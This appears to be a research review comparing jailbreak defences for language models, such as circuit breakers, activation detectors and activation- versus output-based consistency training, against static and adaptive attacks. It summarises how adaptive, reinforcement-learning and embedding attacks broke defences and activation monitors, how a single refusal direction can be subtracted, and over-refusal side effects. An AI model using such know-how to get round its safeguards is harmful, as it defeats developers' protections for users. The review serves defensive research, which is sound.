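RTV caught all 164 of the prompts that Derya and Sunar had generated with their attack on JBShield. When they adapted the attack to RTV, it succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many steps. But RTV did worse than JBShield on ordinary jailbreaks, catching 58% of PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 77% and 97% for JBShield. The model may still refuse some of the prompts that RTV misses. Even so, an attacker would probably try PAIR long before the adaptive attack, which takes much more computation. The 7% figure also comes from the RTV paper's own tests on a single model, and the JBShield paper had reported 0% for its own defence.

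### The lack of safety-trained rivals

These studies say little about whether run-time defences are more robust than behavioural safety training, because most of them did not include a serious example of it:

| Study | Defence | Closest rival to behavioural safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Obidov and colleagues | AttentionSwitch | refusal training on 30 or 120 prompts |
| Assogba and colleagues | CC-Delta | LAT |
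| Saiyed and colleagues | inserted SAE | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | JBShield | SafeDecoding and DRO, which train additions to the model |
| Derya and Sunar | RTV | none |

Only Obidov and colleagues included ordinary refusal training. They fine-tuned each model in full and also trained a version with LoRA adapters, using the same prompts as for AttentionSwitch. With 30 prompts, the fully fine-tuned models rejected 96.1% of attacks on average, close to AttentionSwitch's 96.6%, but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary requests. On Llama, that figure was 4.4%, and the MMLU score fell to roughly chance. Because the training damaged the models so badly, their results are weak evidence of what refusal training can do. By comparison, Yu and colleagues used 10,000 examples for their refusal-training baseline.

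The small baselines still did well sometimes. On DeepSeek with 120 prompts, the LoRA version rejected 99.5% of attacks and wrongly refused 5.2% of XSTest requests, while AttentionSwitch rejected 98.5% and wrongly refused 22.0%. But the LoRA version's MMLU score fell from 49.2 to 29.3. The study is good evidence that scaling heads preserves a model's abilities better when training data is scarce. It doesn't show which approach is more robust when developers have enough data, and the adaptive test didn't include either refusal-trained version.

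LAT is the strongest trained defence in any of these studies. It had a higher safety score than CC-Delta at the 10-point limit on all four models, but it had lower utility on three of them and used roughly twice as much training data. LAT perturbs activations but measures its loss on text, so even this comparison doesn't compare a run-time defence with purely behavioural training.

Most of the models in these studies already had some safety training, so the measured gains show what the run-time defence adds to it. This is useful for a developer who can combine the two, but it does not show whether more or better safety training would have achieved as much. Testing that would require a comparison with a model of the same size that has had good behavioural safety training, using attacks optimised separately against each defence.

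## Controlled comparisons with the same training data

With consistency training, developers can train two copies of a model on the same pairs of prompts, applying the loss to the output text in one (BCT) and to the activations in the other (ACT). If nothing else changes, any difference in robustness comes from where the loss applies. Yu and colleagues also used matched data to compare ReFAT with refusal training, but they trained both models with a loss on text.

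The two main studies reached different results. In October 2025, Irpan and colleagues found that BCT blocked far more jailbreaks than ACT. In May 2026, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell found that ACT usually resisted jailbreaks better than BCT on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer (*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*).

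### How the two losses work

Both methods start with a plain harmful request x and a jailbreak prompt A(x) that contains or rewords it. Suppose x asks how to make an illegal drug, and A(x) puts the same request inside a role-play. The original model refuses x but answers A(x).

For BCT, the developer runs the original model on x and saves its refusal, y. Training then makes the model more likely to write that refusal after the jailbreak:

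$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}} = -\sum_{k}\log p_{\theta}\big(y_k \mid A(x),\, y_{<k}\big), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $\theta$ is the weights during training, and $y_k$ is the k-th token of the refusal. BCT therefore trains the model to refuse jailbreak prompts, using refusals that the model itself wrote.

For ACT, the developer runs the original model on x and saves its activations instead. Training pulls the activations on the jailbreak towards them:

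$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}} = \frac{1}{|L|\,|T|}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{t \in T}\Big\lVert \mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{t,\theta}\big(A(x)\big) - \mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{t,\theta_0}(x)\Big\rVert^2$$

L is the set of all layers, and T is the run of tokens that both prompts end with. In the example, T might include the request if the role-play comes first. If the role-play continues after the request, T contains only the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. The training data contain no refusals. The hope is that the model will refuse the jailbreak if its internal state at the end of the prompt is the same as it would be after the plain request.

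Irpan and colleagues first copied activations directly, without training, to check whether this could work. They used sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, because it gives the same kind of pair: a question on its own, and the question with a wrong answer suggested by the user. Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time normally, 65% when the researchers overwrote its activations at a single layer with those from the plain question, and 86% when they overwrote every layer. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the model could still attend to the user's suggestion while writing its answer.

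### BCT did better on Gemini and Gemma

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues wrapped HarmBench requests in several kinds of jailbreak. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. They tried several learning rates for each method and kept the run that best balanced blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones on separate validation sets.

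The safety tests used 3,108 fixed jailbreak prompts from two datasets, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, including kinds of jailbreak that were absent from training. The helpfulness tests used 191 harmless prompts that look harmful, from XSTest and WildJailbreak. Each figure below is the average over two datasets, in per cent:

| Model | ASR: original | ASR: ACT | ASR: BCT | Harmless requests answered: original | ACT | BCT |
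|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 | 19.4 | 9.5 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 | 19.1 | 10.5 | 83.9 | 85.4 | 81.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 57.8 | 27.0 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 | 47.5 | 14.7 | 95.1 | 97.1 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 | 38.1 | 5.7 | 93.8 | 88.3 | 75.5 |

BCT had the lower attack success rate on all five models. ACT did fairly well on the two Gemma 2 models, but on the newer models most of the jailbreaks that had worked before training still worked. ACT's advantage was that the models kept answering harmless requests, and three of the Gemma models answered slightly more of them than before training.

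Another result for Gemini 2.5 Flash weakens the case that ACT simply strikes a more cautious balance. Irpan and colleagues also trained it on replies written by the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, again with a loss on text alone. The resulting model had an attack success rate of 12.6% and answered 85.1% of harmless requests. It came within about three points of ACT on helpfulness while letting through only a third as many jailbreaks.

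Irpan and colleagues write that they were wrong to expect that ACT, whose loss constrains the model's computation more directly, would either be too hard to train or work significantly better than BCT. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained with both losses had an attack success rate of 6.6% and answered 75.7% of harmless requests, about the same as with BCT alone. The researchers suspect that BCT's gradients swamped the ACT loss, which had a weight of only one ten-thousandth, so a better-balanced combination might still work.

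These were all static tests, so BCT might do worse under adaptive attack.

### ACT did better on reasoning models

Shah and colleagues used static and adaptive attacks. They trained five open-weight reasoning models on about 100 pairs each, plus 100 ordinary harmless prompts to preserve usefulness. The jailbreaks came from PAIR, which rewords a request instead of adding text around it.

For the static test, they used one fixed jailbreak for each of about 100 requests that were not in the training data. For the adaptive test, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker, a language model with seven billion parameters, against each version of each model. The attacker could see the replies and their harmfulness scores but not the weights. It made about 1,800 attempts during its training and then 40 attempts on each test request. A request counted as broken if any attempt worked.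 The table gives attack success rates and MMLU scores, all in per cent:

| Model | Static: ACT | Static: BCT | Adaptive: ACT | Adaptive: BCT | MMLU: original | MMLU: ACT | MMLU: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4 | 51.0 | 14 | 36 | 60.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 18.4 | 0 | 30 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.2 | 14.3 | 33 | 57 | 69.6 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5 | 0.0 | 1 | 1 | 83.1 | 75.2 | 80.7 |
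| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 15 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 73.5 |

Without a defence, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests on every model, so both methods helped a great deal. Under adaptive attack, ACT did better than BCT on four models and tied on GPT-OSS-20B. The static results are more mixed. Shah and colleagues write that attack success was "uniformly lower" with ACT, but their figures show BCT doing slightly better on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning. With so few test requests, only the static gaps on the two Qwen3 models are large enough to trust.

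On Phi-4-reasoning, most of BCT's failures were on the 15 requests that the attacker had trained on. The attacker succeeded on 67% of those but only 6% of the 85 new ones. Against ACT, it succeeded on none of the 100 requests.

The adaptive attacker was probably not very strong. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, it succeeded on 36% of requests with 40 attempts each, while a single fixed jailbreak per request succeeded on 51%. The low adaptive rates for ACT are therefore good evidence that it resists this attacker, but a better one could succeed more often. Shah and colleagues did not test attacks that use the model's gradients, and they acknowledge that such attacks might succeed.

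ACT reduced the models' general ability more than BCT did, lowering MMLU scores by an average of 5.0 points compared with 1.7. The study did not test for over-refusal, which is a serious gap because a model that had become reluctant to answer anything sensitive would have scored well on every jailbreak test. In the experiments on Gemini, BCT's low attack success rate came with many more refusals of harmless requests, and the same could be true of ACT here.

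### Replacing the model's reasoning

Shah and colleagues suspected that BCT works less well on reasoning models because it might teach them to refuse only after reasoning their way there. Its loss covers the whole saved reply, including a long stretch of reasoning that leads to a refusal. ACT's loss covers about six formatting tokens just before the reasoning begins, so the decision to refuse might already be in place by then.

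They tested this by replacing each defended model's reasoning with reasoning the undefended model had written before answering a jailbreak, then having the defended model write the final answer. With ACT, all five models refused at least 98% of the time. With BCT, most models often followed the substituted reasoning and complied. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, a crude measure but good enough for a gap this large.

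Two harder versions of the test on Qwen3-8B gave similar results. When the researchers left the substituted reasoning unfinished, the ACT model continued it for an average of 342 tokens but still refused 95% of the time. When they also supplied the first sentence of a harmful answer, the model refused all 82 requests.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained models specifically against prefilling and measured how much prefilling increased compliance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 52 percentage points before training, 50 after ACT and zero after BCT. On Gemma-3-27B, it was 36 points before training, 80 after ACT and zero after BCT.

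The training pairs explain most of this conflict. Gautam and colleagues used pairs with identical prompts that differed only in the opening of the reply. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are the same whatever follows, which makes the ACT loss zero. Shah and colleagues used pairs with different prompts, where ACT could train the model to refuse, and the refusals then carried over to replies with a harmful opening. The pairs don't explain the result for Gemma, because a loss of zero would leave the model unchanged. Something else in the training must have made it more vulnerable.

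### Why the results reversed

The adaptive attacker cannot be the main reason for the reversal, because ACT already had a large lead on both Qwen3 models in the static test. The studies also used different judges. Irpan and colleagues used a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Shah and colleagues used a version of StrongREJECT and counted scores of at least 0.5 as successful jailbreaks. ACT seems to produce replies that are harder to judge, since it more often led Gemini to play along with a role-play while withholding the harmful information. But the Gemini judge's verdicts matched the researchers' on 91% of a sample chosen to include difficult cases, so judging errors are unlikely to explain a 32-point gap.

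Reasoning is a more plausible cause. Irpan and colleagues turned it off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so BCT only had to teach the model a short refusal. The test with substituted reasoning suggests that BCT's refusals become less reliable when they follow a long chain of thought. A direct test would train the same model with both methods, each with reasoning on and off, but nobody has done this yet.

However, BCT can also fail on models that don't reason before answering. Gautam and colleagues trained five models, most of them ordinary chat models, and BCT had almost no effect on the average attack success rate, which went from 35% to 36% on ClearHarm, stayed at 23% on JailbreakBench, and rose from 23% to 25% on WildJailbreak. Their figures for ACT are unusable because they report exactly the same jailbreak scores for ACT as for BCT in one table, but state in a note to another that they did not test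 ACT on jailbreaks. They also do not make clear whether the test requests came inside jailbreak prompts or on their own.

A shortage of training data might have limited BCT's performance. BCT looked best in the study by Irpan and colleagues, who had the most data, with 830 to 1,330 pairs. Shah and colleagues had about 100, and Gautam and colleagues had between 65 and 175 usable requests per model. But more pairs alone evidently don't make BCT work. When Gautam and colleagues also trained on 4,000 sycophancy prompts, BCT removed only about 5% of the models' bias towards the user's wrong answer on MMLU questions, while ACT removed 97%. Irpan and colleagues had found the two methods about equally good at reducing this bias.

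Shah and colleagues provide some further evidence from prompt injection, where they trained on 500 pairs. Under an adaptive attack, ACT again did better than BCT on four of the five models. On Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded on 59% of test examples with ACT and 94% with BCT. Prompt injection is a different task, and ACT's failure rate was high, but its advantage there did not depend on having only 100 pairs.

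ACT also trained on different tokens in the two sets of experiments. In the experiments on Gemini and Gemma, the shared ending could include the words of the request, and the loss averaged over all those tokens. In the experiments on reasoning models, the reworded jailbreaks shared no words with the plain requests, so the loss applied only to the formatting tokens right before the reply. Zhao and colleagues had found the refusal signal in the positions after the instruction, so ACT may work better when its loss concentrates there. Training the same model both ways would be an easy way to check.

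Tuning probably matters most. Shah and colleagues adjusted the size and placement of ACT's trainable adapters for each model, looking for the largest change that left the model stable. For BCT, they used the same adapter size, learning rate and batch size for every model. ACT could run for up to 70 passes over the training data, while most of the chosen BCT models had trained for four to six. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both methods, and none of their ACT runs on Gemini came close to BCT's robustness, so the learning rate alone doesn't explain ACT's weakness there.

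In both studies, the method that blocked more jailbreaks also had worse side effects. On Gemini, BCT blocked more jailbreaks than ACT but caused more refusals of harmless requests. On the reasoning models, ACT blocked more but lowered MMLU scores further. In the experiments by Gautam and colleagues, BCT barely changed robustness or general ability. This pattern would make sense if the studies mostly differed in how strongly each method changed the model. A fairer comparison would apply each method at many strengths and compare robustness at the same rate of refusing harmless requests.

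BCT may also not be the best way to train for consistent outputs. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "on-policy" version, which usually means training on replies the model generates as it learns rather than on a set saved beforehand. Shah and Angell, two of the researchers behind the ACT results on reasoning models, also worked on this paper.

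### How each method changes activations

BCT and ACT change the model's internals in different ways. While training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues measured both losses during each run. BCT increased the distance between the activations on the two prompts, even as the outputs became more alike. ACT reduced that distance but barely lowered the BCT loss.

Gautam and colleagues found the same split in the same model, again on sycophancy. They added two methods, one that matches the internal values of the feed-forward networks and one, AttCT, that matches attention patterns. For each method, they measured the average change in activations from the original model to the trained one. At layer 13, the changes from ACT and the two new methods pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.79. BCT's change was nearly at right angles to theirs, and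 in a deeper layer it pointed partly the opposite way.

All four methods still acted through the residual stream. When the researchers added one method's change to the original model and then cancelled its effect on the residual stream at a later layer, nearly all of its influence on the answers disappeared. ACT's effect was also highly concentrated. Copying a single activation at layer 26 from the ACT model into the original model recovered 78% of the improvement on the questions that training had fixed.

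Shah and colleagues found a similar concentration with jailbreaks. They averaged the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's at the formatting tokens, which gave one direction per layer. Adding this direction to the original Qwen3-8B raised its refusals of jailbreaks from about 1% to 100%, and subtracting it from the ACT model cut refusals from 96% to about 1%. Adding the direction at full strength also made the original model refuse 21% of harmless prompts. At half strength, the model refused no harmless prompts because of the direction, but it refused only 61% of jailbreaks.

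The finding does not hold equally for all models. On Qwen3-1.7B, the direction controlled refusal just as well but made the original model refuse 56% of harmless prompts. On Gemma-4-E4B, subtracting the direction did not weaken the defence, and on GPT-OSS-20B, subtraction produced no usable results.

In the Qwen3 models, most of ACT's defence depends on a single direction. An attacker with the weights of both the original and the trained model could compute that direction and remove most of the defence, as Arditi and colleagues had done with ordinary refusal training. ACT can therefore make a model robust to reworded prompts while leaving it open to this attack. ReFAT and DeepRefusal, unlike ACT, train against dependence on a single direction.

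### Training on activations without a diagnosis

ACT's loss treats every dimension of the activations alike, whether it represents harm, refusal or the topic of the conversation. Its only guidance comes from the pair of prompts, which BCT also uses. Comparing the two methods can therefore show whether applying the loss to activations helps, but not whether understanding jailbreaks does.

Both methods also train the model to copy whatever it does on the plain prompt, good or bad. Africa and Mani (2026) showed this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. ACT and BCT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by 55 and 49 percentage points respectively. But they increased sycophancy by 19 and 10 points, because the models were often already sycophantic on the plain prompts.

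The same could happen with jailbreaks if a model sometimes answers plain harmful requests. Irpan and colleagues removed such cases from their training data. Shah and colleagues say they chose jailbreaks that worked on the original model, but they don't mention checking that it refused the plain requests. Any harmful answers among the saved replies would have taught the BCT models to comply, and the corresponding activations could have done the same to the ACT models.

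AttCT reduced jailbreaks on two models even though tests only partly supported the hypothesis behind it. Gautam and colleagues hypothesised that jailbreaks work by drawing the model's attention away from the request and towards the surrounding text. In tests on three models, jailbreak prompts did shift attention in this way, but by about as much when the model refused as when it complied, so the shift did not explain which jailbreaks succeeded. AttCT, which trains the model to keep its attention patterns the same, still cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 51% to 23% on Gemma-3-4B and from 49% to 24% on Gemma-3-27B. But it raised the rate from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything before training.

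Shah and colleagues suggest restricting ACT's loss to the layers, attention heads or tokens that matter most for refusal. That would bring the method closer to a defence based on a diagnosis and allow a better test. Researchers could train one model to match activations only along the directions that carry harmfulness and refusal, and another along the same number of random directions, using identical pairs and equal training strength. If the first model were clearly more robust, the benefit would come from knowing which directions matter.

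## Re-evaluation by outside researchers with stronger automated attacks

Outside researchers have broken circuit breakers with several kinds of automated attack, two of which reached a success rate of 100%. But when researchers also ran the same attack on an undefended model, circuit breakers usually blocked a large share of the attempts that succeeded on that model. One study also attacked R2D2, the adversarially fine-tuned model, and found it much weaker than circuit breakers against attacks that neither had been trained on. Most of this testing was on circuit breakers, so it is weak evidence about ReFAT and other later defences.

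### What an adaptive test must specify

Adaptive attacks vary in strength, depending on the attacker's access to the model, knowledge of the defence, computing power and number of tries at each request.

Attacks on R2D2 show how much it can matter to fit the attack to the defence. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used an automated search that reads the model's token probabilities and runs for up to 10,000 steps. They started the search from a prompt chosen to suit R2D2, and it succeeded on all 50 requests. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) reports that the same kind of search succeeded on only 12% of 50 requests when it started from a more general prompt. The two studies used different requests and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain an 88-point gap.

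Nasr and colleagues tested how much it helps an attacker to know how a defence works. They used MELON, which defends against prompt injection by running the model twice and comparing its actions. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

An attacker's computing power and number of tries on the target are separate limits. A standard GCG run evaluates about 256,000 candidate prompts on the attacker's own copy of a model, but the attacker may send only the best one to the target. An attacker without a copy has to test candidates on the target itself, which uses up tries. More tries can make a defence less effective, because the attacker needs only one success. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), an attack with one try per request succeeded on 56% as many requests with a prompt-screening filter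 as without it. With 100 tries per request, it succeeded on 88% as many. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. They recommend comparing methods at the same number of responses.

Adaptive attacks still succeed more often than static ones on recent models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), static templates almost never worked, while an adaptive search succeeded in about 5% to 9% of attempts.

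### Circuit breakers under stronger attacks

Zou and colleagues reported that attacks on the input embeddings succeeded only 15.7% of the time against Mistral-7B and 9.6% against Llama-3-8B, both with circuit breakers. These figures were suspiciously low because an attacker who can change the input vectors without limit should nearly always succeed in forcing the desired output, as researchers had found in other areas of machine learning.

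In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack and broke both released models on 100% of requests. Derya and Sunar cite this result as a benchmark for testing such defences. Better tuning alone raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. The rest of the increase, nearly half of the final score, came from generating several answers per request and counting the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

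This result refutes the claim that circuit breakers withstand embedding attacks, but it matters little for hosted models, whose users can't submit raw vectors. Such attacks also broke ordinary models, so the 100% figure does not show that circuit breakers are worse than other defences.

Attacks that use only typed prompts are a more realistic test. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post from the same month, reports that the defended model was moderately vulnerable to a variation on the attacks in the original study and highly vulnerable to a new white-box attack. The evidence was closer to a case study than a benchmark, and one commenter objected that part of the attack had been tuned on the single request used to test it. The post also reports that circuit breakers greatly increased refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so some of the apparent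 robustness may come from a general reluctance to answer. It still describes the method as a major advance.

The defence did far better against attacks prepared on another model. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to generate adversarial suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat. With 200 tries per request, these suffixes broke the original model on 95 of 100 test requests. They then added circuit breakers to the same model, using the published training code, and the attack failed on all 100. When they extended the test to all 520 AdvBench requests, it succeeded on 10. These figures are good evidence that circuit breakers stop prompts optimised against the undefended model, but they don't show what happens when an attacker optimises against the defended one, as the later studies did.

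*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple attack that needs only the model's text output and tries random variations of a request until one works. With up to 10,000 tries, it broke circuit breakers on 52% of requests. The attack in *Adversarial Reasoning* reads token probabilities and sends 240 prompts per request. It succeeded on 44% of requests against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers.

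*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) presents a stronger version of GCG, an attack that needs white-box access. The new version raised the success rate against circuit breakers from 2% to 23% on 200 HarmBench requests. The abstract gives the increase as 2% to 50%, but the 50% figure covers only requests on which an attack had already beaten the undefended model. This leaves out the harder requests and makes the defence look weaker than it was.

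The most damaging result for circuit breakers came in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench. They used reinforcement learning to turn a language model without safety training into an attacker. They gave it the original paper's description of the defence, along with the target's answer and a score for each attempt. The attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each request, and training updated its weights to favour prompts that scored well. The score drew on the target's token probabilities, so the attack as described needs more access than many hosted models provide. Unlike the embedding attack, it produces prompts that anybody could type.

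The table sets the results for typed prompts beside those for undefended models, as attack success rates in per cent:

| Re-test | Access used | Llama with circuit breakers | Undefended Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 100 requests | prompts made for the undefended model | 0 | 95 |
| Geisler and colleagues | white-box | 23 | 73 |
| *Adversarial Reasoning* | token probabilities | 44 | 88 |
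| Hughes and colleagues | text only | 52 | 94 |
| Nasr and colleagues | token probabilities | 100 | not reported |

Hughes and colleagues used Llama 3.1 as the undefended model, which is newer than the version with circuit breakers, so that comparison is less exact. In the three middle rows, circuit breakers reduced the attack success rate by 45% to 68%. They helped against these attacks, but much less than the original study suggested.

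Cygnet, the Llama-3 version that adds other defences to circuit breakers, followed a similar pattern. The attack in *Adversarial Reasoning* succeeded against Cygnet on at most 2% of requests when it used prompts tuned on other models. Hughes and colleagues broke Cygnet on only 5% of requests with their standard attack, but on 67% after they adjusted the test set-up for Cygnet. The 67% includes many incomplete answers, because Cygnet stopped partway through 90% of the answers that their classifier marked as harmful, though often after revealing some harmful information.

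### Circuit breakers and R2D2 under the same attacks

These re-tests show that strong attacks can break circuit breakers, but not whether behavioural safety training would have done better. *Adversarial Reasoning* includes the most useful comparison, because it reports the same five attacks on both kinds of defence. The figures are success rates in per cent on 50 HarmBench requests, which the researchers checked by hand:

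| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Search from a general starting prompt | 100 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| PAIR | 66 | 22 | 32 | 98 |
| TAP-Transfer | 76 | 32 | 40 | 100 |
| Adversarial Reasoning | 88 | 44 | 70 | 100 |

R2D2 blocked GCG, the attack used in its training, but the last three attacks, whose prompts are in ordinary language, broke it almost every time. Circuit breakers were more robust to all three. The test used only 50 requests, so a difference of ten points could easily be chance, but the gaps for PAIR and TAP-Transfer are about 60 points.

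This supports the original claim that circuit breakers generalise better than R2D2, and it comes from researchers who were testing an attack rather than promoting a defence. As in the original comparison, the two Mistral-based models started from different fine-tunes, which could explain part of the gap. R2D2 is also an early form of adversarial fine-tuning, and the comparison doesn't cover CAT or the newer methods that train a model to reason about safety.

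### The other defences that Nasr and colleagues broke

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, and circuit breakers were the only one that used the model's internal representations. The others included defensive prompts, fine-tuning on output text and separate text classifiers. Attack success rates for ten of them and for circuit breakers were:

| Defence | Approach | Threat | Success of adaptive attack |
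|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | training on activations | jailbreaks | 100% |
| RPO | optimised text added to the prompt | jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| StruQ | fine-tuning on output text | prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | fine-tuning on output text | prompt injection | 96% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | markers or repeated instructions in the prompt | prompt injection | above 95% |
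| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | text classifiers | prompt injection | above 90% |
| PIGuard | text classifier | prompt injection | 71% |
| MELON | second run of the model | prompt injection | 76–95% |

Nasr and colleagues rightly warn against ranking the defences by these figures. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and mostly kept the benchmark from that defence's original paper. PIGuard's low figure may reflect a better defence, a harder benchmark or a less suitable attack.

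The table also contains no behavioural safety training against jailbreaks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign come closest, because they fine-tune a model on text, but they teach it to ignore instructions hidden in documents, not to refuse harmful requests. RPO is the only other jailbreak defence, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The study therefore can't show whether a loss on activations gives more or less protection than a loss on text. It is strong evidence, though, that low scores on static tests mean little, whatever the kind of defence. MetaSecAlign, for example, went from 2% on a static benchmark to 96% under adaptive attack.

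Detectors that read activations instead of text can still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Bailey and colleagues found in December 2024 that activation monitors which caught ordinary jailbreaks could fail against attackers who targeted the monitors. Derya and Sunar reached a similar conclusion when they re-tested JBShield.

### The cost of breaking a defence

Two defences can both end at 100% and still differ greatly in how hard they are to break. Suppose that each try against one model has a 5% chance of success and each try against another has a 0.5% chance, and that tries are independent. After N tries, the chance of at least one success is

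$$P(N) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

where p is the chance of success on a single try. After 2,000 tries, it is above 99.9% for both models. But the attacker needs 20 tries on average for the first model and 200 for the second. A tenfold increase in effort could matter a great deal if the developer limits queries or bans accounts that send suspicious prompts.

A commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* argued that if an attacker needs four times as many GCG runs for each success, circuit breakers have achieved a strong result even though they can be broken. Nasr and colleagues applied a stricter standard and deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power to find out whether a defence works at all. Both positions are reasonable for different threats. Needing more runs can discourage a casual user, but it protects less against a well-funded attacker, or once somebody has published a prompt that others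 can copy.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose a measure of this cost:

$$C_{\tau} = \bar{C}(\lambda_{\tau}), \qquad \lambda_{\tau} = \min\{\lambda : \hat{R}(\lambda)\ge\tau\}$$

Here λ is the number of queries allowed per request, and $\hat{R}$ is the share of requests that the attack breaks within that limit. $\lambda_{\tau}$ is the smallest limit at which this share reaches a chosen level τ, which Ehghaghi and colleagues set to one half. $C_{\tau}$ is the average computation, $\bar{C}$, that the attack uses per request at that limit.

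Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The training raised the computation PAIR needed to break half the requests from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion arithmetic operations. For a set of fixed templates, the increase was smaller, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion. GCG was more successful against the safety-trained version, breaking 67% of requests within the budget. On the original model it broke 36%, so it never reached half. The researchers suggest that the training covered only natural-language attacks. The budget was ten steps, a small fraction of a standard GCG run, and a longer attack might have changed the comparison.

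The measure also makes large models look more robust than they are. GCG used 20 times as much computation on the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on the one with half a billion. But each step on the larger model takes roughly 15 times as much computation, so the attacker needed only slightly more steps. This problem doesn't arise when researchers compare two defences on the same model.

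Other studies count the rounds or money an attack takes. The attack in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) eventually broke every model on every request. It took an average of 1.6 rounds on Llama-3.1-8B and 55.4 on Gemma-7B, although the models are similar in size. Most requests succeeded almost immediately, but a few took many rounds and accounted for much of the average. A test with a low limit on rounds would have counted those few as safe.

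Hughes and colleagues reported that getting their attack to succeed on about half of the requests cost $9 for GPT-4o, $41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3,428 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now old. Their makers did not disclose all their defences, so the differences in cost can't be attributed to any one defence, but they do show that safety measures in real products can change an attacker's costs by a factor of several hundred.

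None of these studies of attack effort compares an interpretability-derived defence with behavioural safety training on the same model. The re-tests suggest that circuit breakers increase the effort an attack requires, since attacks with the same budget succeeded on fewer requests when circuit breakers were in place. It isn't known whether good behavioural training would increase that effort more.

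### Training against a live attacker

Nasr and colleagues conclude from image classifiers that only training against freshly optimised attacks gives meaningful robustness. That would explain the failure of circuit breakers without reference to activations. If they are right, developers should worry less about where they apply the loss and more about whether the attacks used in training are re-optimised as the model changes.

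The three trained defences that they broke all used fixed training examples, which fits the claim, but they did not attack R2D2, CAT, LAT or any other jailbreak defence that re-optimises its perturbations during training. They did break Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector trained against an adapting attacker, so such training is evidently not enough by itself. Their attack redirected the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

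R2D2 fits a narrower part of the claim, that such training protects only against the kinds of attack it uses. Even its resistance to GCG may be fragile, since fresh GCG attacks often succeeded against the R2D2 model that Lan and colleagues trained. More importantly, circuit breakers were trained without a live attacker and still generalised better than R2D2 to PAIR and TAP-Transfer. The rule that only training with a live attacker works would have misled a developer choosing between these two methods.

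Searching for text attacks takes a lot of computation, which may explain why the rule has worked less well for language models than for images. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), the R2D2-style baseline ran GCG for 11 to 29 steps in each round of training, compared with 500 in a standard test, so the model trained against much weaker attacks than it would face later. Even with so few steps, updating the model's weights took less than 3% of the total computation. CAT, LAT and ReFAT avoid this search, but their perturbations may not resemble the changes a typed prompt can cause.

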